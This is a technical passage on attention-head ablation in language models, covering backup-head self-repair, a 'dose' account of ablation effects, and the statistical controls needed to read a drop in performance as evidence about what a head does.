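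Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient-based score gains almost as much from the same comparison. Only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, so a ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors near the top. The eight highest-scoring heads included four of the known backups, and the top 20 included six.

The labels also favour scores based on removing the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by their direct effects after the same removal. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect, which is close to the original procedure, gives an AUC of 0.971.

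### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

The paper proves that some backups are invisible to any score that looks at each head separately in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the main set is on and 0 when it is off. Let $b$ be a backup and $n$ an irrelevant head, with activations $a_b$ and $a_n$ that both normally equal 1. The strength of the right answer in the output is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

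and $a_n$ doesn't appear in it. The four relevant cases are easy to work out:

| | Also remove $b$ | Also remove $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Main set on | 1 | 1 |
| Main set off | 0 | 1 |

With the main set on, removing either head leaves the strength at 1. The slope with respect to $a_b$ is $1 - q = 0$, the same as the slope with respect to $a_n$. The two heads also have the same activation, so any score built only from activation, slope and single-removal effect must rate them equally, including the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. With the main set off, removing $b$ destroys the answer, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

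The proof doesn't cover scores that compare heads with one another. For example, the score in the last row of the earlier table ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers. It identifies the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation does, but it doesn't require removing any heads. The backups in GPT-2 small also aren't perfectly dormant, since they add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model.

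### Does any damage wake the backups?

The known backups score highly because they respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any sufficiently serious damage. To test this, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the main set, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, which is no better than a random order.

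A second control held the normalisation scales at their values in the intact network, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads fell to slightly below zero. This shows that normalisation did not produce the backups, though it had added noise to the search for them.

The ranking also held up under other replacement values, with an AUC of 0.974 for mean ablation and 0.961 for resampling. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave an AUC of at most 0.753 with any replacement.

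Two further tests checked whether the eight highest-scoring heads do the backups' job. Freezing them at their outputs from the intact network after the name movers were removed lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets. Removing them along with the name movers gave less convincing evidence, because the resulting margin was 0.99 away from the one produced by removing the known backups, only somewhat closer than the 1.24 for random sets. The method finds heads that do some of the repair, but its list isn't interchangeable with the list of known backups.

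Results beyond this circuit are weaker. The score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also starts from a main set of heads, which a researcher may not know for a new task.

### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that certain later components counteract a signal all the time. In their account, an ablation weakens that signal, so these components counteract it less, and researchers record the change as repair. No component starts to help when another fails, as the term "backup" would suggest.

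An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a component responds gradually or switches on at some point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal in steps. They pair each prompt with a partner that calls for the opposite answer. If the component under test has activation $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on the partner, they define the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the activation to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

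$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer.

The earlier head outputs 5.0 on half the inputs and 5.2 on the rest, so the midpoint is 5.1. For an input on which the head normally outputs 5.0, the contrast is 0.2, and replacing the output with zero gives a dose of 2 × 5.1 / 0.2 = 51 on this scale.

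| Replacement | Dose when the head would output 5.0 | Dose when it would output 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled, 5.0 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled, 5.2 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | +51 | −51 |

Replacing the head's output with its mean removes the signal. Replacing it with a resampled value either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it. Replacing it with zero has the same effect as a greatly exaggerated 5.0, which is the right signal for half the inputs and the wrong one for the rest.

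Real ablations give uneven doses too. The dose from mean ablation averages near 0 on a balanced dataset, but the dose formula divides by the contrast, so pairs with a small contrast receive large doses. In the true-or-false experiments, doses reached 5.1 in magnitude. For one IOI name mover, mean ablation gave 40% of pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for another.

### A straight-line response

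Ahmad and colleagues measure what a later unit $r$ contributes at each dose by swapping its activation for the one it has on the partner prompt and recording how far the right answer's margin falls. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they find that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

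The slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the unit responds to the signal, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution when the signal is neutral. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B, with $\mathrm{own}_r = -0.393$ and $\gamma_r = -0.398$. By the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 at the normal dose, by 0.39 at the midpoint and by almost nothing when the signal is fully reversed. A researcher who replaced the signal with its midpoint would credit the neuron with 0.40 of repair, although it would still be lowering the right answer's margin. This case corresponds to the erasure row of McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

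The main evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer, and the experimenters varied the dose on those neurons. They chose the later units in advance from the weights alone, selecting those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of 81 such units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

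The figure of 68 depends on the line's slope, not on how well the line fits, and the line fits some of these units poorly. As a better test of the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The line accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, the test supports a smooth response but can't rule out a gentle curve. Most responses levelled off beyond −1, so the formula can't predict what happens at a dose of 51.

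Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the signal neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment correlated about equally well with the units' contributions in the intact model, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

On IOI, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the three name movers and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover in layer 10 had the steepest slope, −0.886, while the steepest among the backup heads was −0.127. The other negative name mover had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when they varied the layer-10 head together with the name movers. This suggests that the other head had been responding mainly to the layer-10 head.

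### Standing opposition or a real takeover

A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, which doesn't by itself show that the head opposed the right answer beforehand. For example, if the main set's signal $q$ shrinks gradually from 1 to 0, the dormant backup in the proof above contributes $1 - q$, a straight line with a slope of −1. This backup is a counterweight by the definition of Ahmad and colleagues, yet it never opposes the answer.

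The two cases differ in the sign of the head's contribution in the intact model, and IOI contains both. The negative name movers lower the right name's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the name movers are removed, which fits the idea of standing opposition. The backup name movers already raise that logit in the intact model and raise it more once the name movers are gone, which is closer to a takeover. The takeover seems to be gradual, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the response grew as more of the three name movers were removed. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues that repair is a fixed response to a changing input, but such a response doesn't require every backup head to lower the right name's logit in the intact model.

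Ahmad and colleagues also say they haven't ruled out a component that stays inactive until an ablation switches it on. Their main experiments cover one kind of question, with the answer read at one position. On IOI, the fits depend heavily on the normal dose. Without that dose, one head that the intervention can't reach appeared to follow the line, and two heads that it can reach no longer did.

### One cause or several

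The two groups' sharpest apparent disagreement is about normalisation, but their figures measure different things. Rushing and Nanda put its share at possibly 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5%. The control in *Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a third measure.

| Source | Intervention | Estimated share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling single heads on ordinary text | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
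| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zeroing three name movers on IOI | About 20% of the backups' growth in effect |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving one or two neurons towards their value on a partner prompt | At most 4.5% of the change in three units' contributions |

The lowest estimate comes from the intervention least likely to shorten the residual stream. Moving a neuron towards its value on a partner prompt replaces one strong signal with another, and at large doses the stream can grow. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit doesn't carry over to deletion, where they would still hold the normalisation scale fixed. Their result therefore shows that self-repair can occur with almost no help from normalisation, but normalisation may still play a substantial part when an experimenter closes a gate.

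The dose account may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If the replacement comes from a random prompt, the dose varies with the prompt, so even a unit with a fixed slope will respond differently each time. But they also found that different neurons do the repair on different text, and a fixed slope for each neuron doesn't explain which neurons do so on a given text.

The evidence so far favours several causes. Normalisation has an effect whenever removing a head changes the length of the residual stream vector. Some neurons and heads that counteracted the removed head's output do so less, and some heads take over its task. The straight line may describe these last two causes equally well, but nobody has yet tested it on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the most variation.

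## How the metric, the data and the controls change what a drop means

Self-repair can make a head look dispensable even when the model uses it. A large drop can also exaggerate a head's role in a task, because removing a head that supplies something general to later layers can damage many tasks even if the head doesn't compute the answer to any of them.

Huang tested for this in GPT-2 small with the copying task from the comparison of hooks, in which the model completes a repeated list of four words. Counting from zero, the five heads whose removal did the most damage were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. Four of the five are in the first two layers, with at least ten layers after them.

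Copying of this kind usually relies on an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which word came just before. A large drop from masking an early head could therefore mean that the head is part of the copying mechanism, or that it supplies something nearly every later component uses.

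### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

Huang used sums of two numbers up to 20 as a comparison task. GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time. Severe damage can lower accuracy there, but damage that leaves the right word ranked first does not.

Log-probability can fall in both cases. It averaged −7.44 nats for the right sums and −0.83 nats (a probability of about 44%) for the right words. If removing a head lowers the right word's log-probability by 0.41 nats, its probability falls from 44% to 29%, but accuracy stays the same as long as no other word exceeds 29%.

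A floor at chance accuracy can also make chosen heads look no different from random ones. Keng and Sun compared removing the highest-ranked components of Llama-3.1-8B with removing random ones. When the model had to pick a term's definition, accuracy fell from 76.1% to chance (20%) after 20 removals, much faster than with random components. When it had to judge whether a term was jargon, both kinds of removal caused similar, shallow declines. Keng and Sun suggest that the second task relies on many components. But the intact model scored only 58.8% on it, and guessing gives 50%, so accuracy could fall only 8.8 points before reaching chance.

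### Redundant for perplexity, needed for memorised text

Whether a head counts as redundant depends on what the experimenter measures. One common measure, perplexity, is $e$ raised to the loss per token, so lower is better. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained 0/1 gates on three models with frozen weights, closing as many gates as possible without raising the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested the models on passages that each had memorised from its training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

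| Model | Heads closed | Perplexity | Passages reproduced | Perplexity, random heads closed | Passages reproduced, random heads closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 5,540 → 473 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Removing 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads slightly improves its perplexity but destroys 91.5% of its ability to reproduce memorised passages. Perplexity averaged over ordinary text hides this loss because few tokens in that text depend on verbatim recall.

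Much of the fall comes from the strictness of the test, in which a single wrong token disqualifies a passage. In GPT-2-XL, 8.5% of passages survived, which is the share expected over 32 tokens if each token independently had a 92.6% chance of staying the same. The count could only go down, because the intact models reproduced every passage by construction.

Removing random heads helps to separate general damage from an effect on memory. In GPT-2-XL, this left even fewer memorised passages intact than closing the supposedly redundant heads did, but it also damaged the model so badly that it couldn't predict ordinary text, and such a model won't recite its training data either. (The paper lists identical random counts for GPT-2-XL in a second experiment that closed fewer heads, so one set may be a copying error.) The Pythia results are more informative, because closing random heads harmed perplexity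 far more than closing the supposedly redundant ones, yet left more memorised passages intact. With 50-token passages, however, the two removals reduced memorisation about equally.

In GPT-2-XL, closing the chosen heads also halved the margin between the model's two most likely tokens on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, but lowered it only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. But memorised text is more predictable to begin with, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro haven't yet compared it with equally predictable text that the model never memorised.

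Gates trained on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, closed a different and smaller set of heads. The number of passages the models reproduced still fell by 64% to 80%. The models therefore had no single set of redundant heads, even when the criterion was always how well they predicted ordinary text.

### Choosing heads on one half of the data

Chance inflates the largest of many measured drops, just as it inflates the largest of many gains. If none of 144 heads mattered and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the five largest drops would still average about 0.11 nats. On fresh prompts, the average drop for the same five heads would be close to zero.

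Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads on one half and measured them on the other. On the second half, removing one of these heads caused an average drop of 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474. This averages five separate removals, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together. Huang tried only zero as the replacement value, so part of the drop may come from that choice.

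The effects of all 144 heads measured on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance had little influence on the choice. But both halves used the same sentence format and the same pool of words. When Michel and colleagues compared different kinds of text in 2019, the correlation was lower, though still above 0.5.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) separates its data more strictly. It screens heads on one set of prompts, ranks those that pass on a second and measures the final effect on a third. The final test shares no names or sentence templates with the prompts used for selection, and the replacement values also come from separate prompts. This guards against selecting heads that matter only for particular names or a particular wording.

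Even within one task, the choice of prompt can change which heads rank as most influential, so a list based on a single prompt can be a poor guide to the task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, picked the 16 most influential heads of Pythia-410M separately for different copying prompts. Averaged over seven training runs of the model, two such lists shared 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for random lists. In one run they shared only 6.7%, barely more than chance.

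### Testing many heads at once

If no head matters, testing each of 144 heads at p < 0.01 yields about 1.4 false positives on average. The chance of at least one is about 76% if the tests are independent. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the average rises to about ten false positives.

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers 0.01 to about 0.00007 for 144 heads. This makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects. Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses this method to screen about 630 million possible connections between components of GPT-2 small. A threshold of 0.01 alone would admit about six million of them by chance.

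*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard analyses, found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. To check for such false findings, an experimenter can run the whole head-selection procedure on an untrained copy of the model.

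### Matched controls

A drop is easier to interpret when compared with the drop from masking other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets matched by layer. Each matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, and excluded the chosen heads.

| Heads | Average cost per head on held-out prompts | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 nats | – |
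| 1,000 random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set reached 0.412, so p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. Being in an early layer therefore doesn't explain the damage by itself. But this test is easy to pass, because the chosen heads were the five most damaging of 144 and the ranking barely changed between the two halves, so almost no other five could match them. Any model whose heads differ consistently would give a similar result, whatever the heads do.

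Matching control heads by layer is more informative when the experimenter chose the tested heads for a reason other than the damage their removal causes. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in the text and used the model's internal activity to pick four heads, all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

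*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models interpret ambiguous words, also used heads from the same layer as a control. In one comparison, the chosen heads mattered more than the controls earlier in training but not by the end. Comparing the same two sets of heads can therefore lead to different conclusions at different stages of training.

Comparison with random heads can also change what a moderate drop means. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, had 17 models complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Some heads, which they call novelty heads, attend to the symbol that occurs only once, as human readers tend to. Removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the model relies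 on novelty heads more than on others.

The random sets matched the novelty heads in number but not in layer, and a smaller experiment on the same model shows why this matters. In the main comparison, novelty heads had been less important than repetition heads, which attend to repeated symbols. But when Pinier and colleagues compared 130 novelty heads with 130 repetition heads from roughly the same layers, removing the novelty heads lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the repetition heads lowered it by 5.5. The layer match was imperfect, however, and the smaller experiment didn't use the most typical novelty heads. Pinier and colleagues say that controls matched by layer would help to separate the effect of which heads are removed from the effect of where they are.

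In this experiment too, which removal did more harm depended on the metric. Removing the 130 repetition heads lowered log-probability less than removing random sets of 25 heads (0.059 nats against 0.090) but lowered accuracy more (5.5 points against 3.8). The differences are small, and the comparison used only five random sets.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested Gemma and other models on everyday reasoning problems. They compared heads that respond to an abstract relation, such as "north of", with heads that respond to the particular objects in the problem. In Gemma-4-12B, removing the object-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while removing the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random heads. Without the random sets for comparison, a reader might have taken any decline from removing the relation-sensitive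 heads as evidence that the model uses them. But the object-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and the random sets weren't matched by layer, so depth could account for some of the difference.

### Heads that attend to the first token

The softmax makes every head's attention weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, called an attention sink. At least 70% of heads do this by Xu's criterion in some models with 410 million to about a billion parameters.

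Attention-sink heads can rank highest when heads are ordered by causal effect. Baherwani and colleagues compared each Pythia model just before and just after it learned a task. One head at a time, they replaced the earlier model's attention pattern with the later one and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. Many of the heads with the largest effect were turning into sinks, so they excluded every head whose attention to the first token had risen at every position.

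They don't explain why such heads ranked so highly. Perhaps the new pattern nearly switches the head off. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that sink tokens have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, so a head that attends mainly to them may output little. The gain would then come from removing the head's previous, harmful output.

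The exclusion makes sense in a search for interpretable patterns, but the heads that remain are no longer simply the most influential ones. The paper's chance level for the overlap between lists implies that the exclusion removed roughly 30% to 70% of Pythia-410M's heads, depending on the training run.

Zeroing heads gives different results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and scored the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing heads with strong attention to the first token consistently made little difference. In multimodal models, however, the study of omni-LLMs found that removing some sink heads improved performance, while removing others with similar scores clearly harmed it. Strong attention to the first token is therefore not enough to classify a head as redundant.

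Sink heads also weaken random controls. If most heads in a model are sinks and removing one rarely matters, removing a random set will do little damage, and almost any active head will look important by comparison. For each of eight selected heads, *ObserverBench* (2026) instead uses a control head from the same layer that shares the same keys and values, attends about as selectively, and has an output of similar size. On 256 new prompts, mean-ablating the selected heads still lowered the right answer's margin much more than ablating the controls.

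### Is the damage specific to the task?

None of these controls shows whether a head matters for one task in particular. To test this, Huang measured how much removing each head worsened performance on copying and subtracted how much it worsened performance on arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen five, so removing them also worsened arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as copying. For random sets, the middle 90% of differences ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, and p was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

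The same five heads therefore matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Three of those five were in the first layer, which also suggests that a head's early position isn't enough to tell whether its effect is specific to copying.

Arithmetic is a weak comparison task, however, because neither model can do it. A lower log-probability for the right sum may only mean that the model has become less likely to answer with a number. A second task that the model does well would be a better test.

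Quirke measures the drop on the target task and subtracts the largest drop among several comparison tasks. For the five heads that Qwen2.5-7B needed for clock-time sums, the difference is 1.389 nats. In 13 of the 18 combinations of three models and six kinds of prompt, masking a set of five heads caused cleanly selective damage. Because Quirke also ranked the heads by this score, a test on new prompts is especially important.

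### Double dissociation

If removing a set of heads ruins translation but leaves copying intact, the heads may be specific to translation, or translation may be more fragile and fail first under any disturbance. The second explanation becomes much less likely if removing another set of heads ruins copying but leaves translation intact, because a more fragile task should degrade more under both removals. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries.

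Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7B. Token induction heads copy the next token, and concept induction heads carry the meaning of a whole word. The experiment used mean ablation and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or convert.

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense tokens | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
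|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Concept induction heads | Little change | Accuracy falls | Little change |

In the last column, neither removal alone does much harm, because the model can copy an English word either token by token or through its meaning. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

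Feucht and colleagues selected the heads using different prompts from those in this test, and each set of heads acts as a control for the other. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was weaker for single-token words, perhaps because token heads can also help with meaning in that case.

*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) had earlier found double dissociations for every pair of tasks it tested in models fine-tuned on both tasks at once. Feucht and colleagues show that heads can also specialize in different tasks without such fine-tuning.

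### A ladder of claims

Huang arranges claims about a head in order of strength:

1. **Correlation.** The head's activity accompanies the behaviour. For example, it attends to the word the model is about to copy.
2. **Decodability.** A classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. **Intervention effect.** Changing the head's output changes performance.
4. **Specific causal contribution.** The change affects this task more than others.
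5. **Mechanistic role.** The experimenter knows what the head computes and how that produces the behaviour.

Huang places the five GPT-2 heads on the third rung because their effect held up on new prompts and was larger than that of the matched controls. The DistilGPT2 heads also passed the specificity test, which supports placing them on the fourth rung, at least with arithmetic as the comparison. Reaching the fifth rung would take other experiments, such as copying a head's output from one prompt to another. The leading clock-time head in Quirke's study failed that test.
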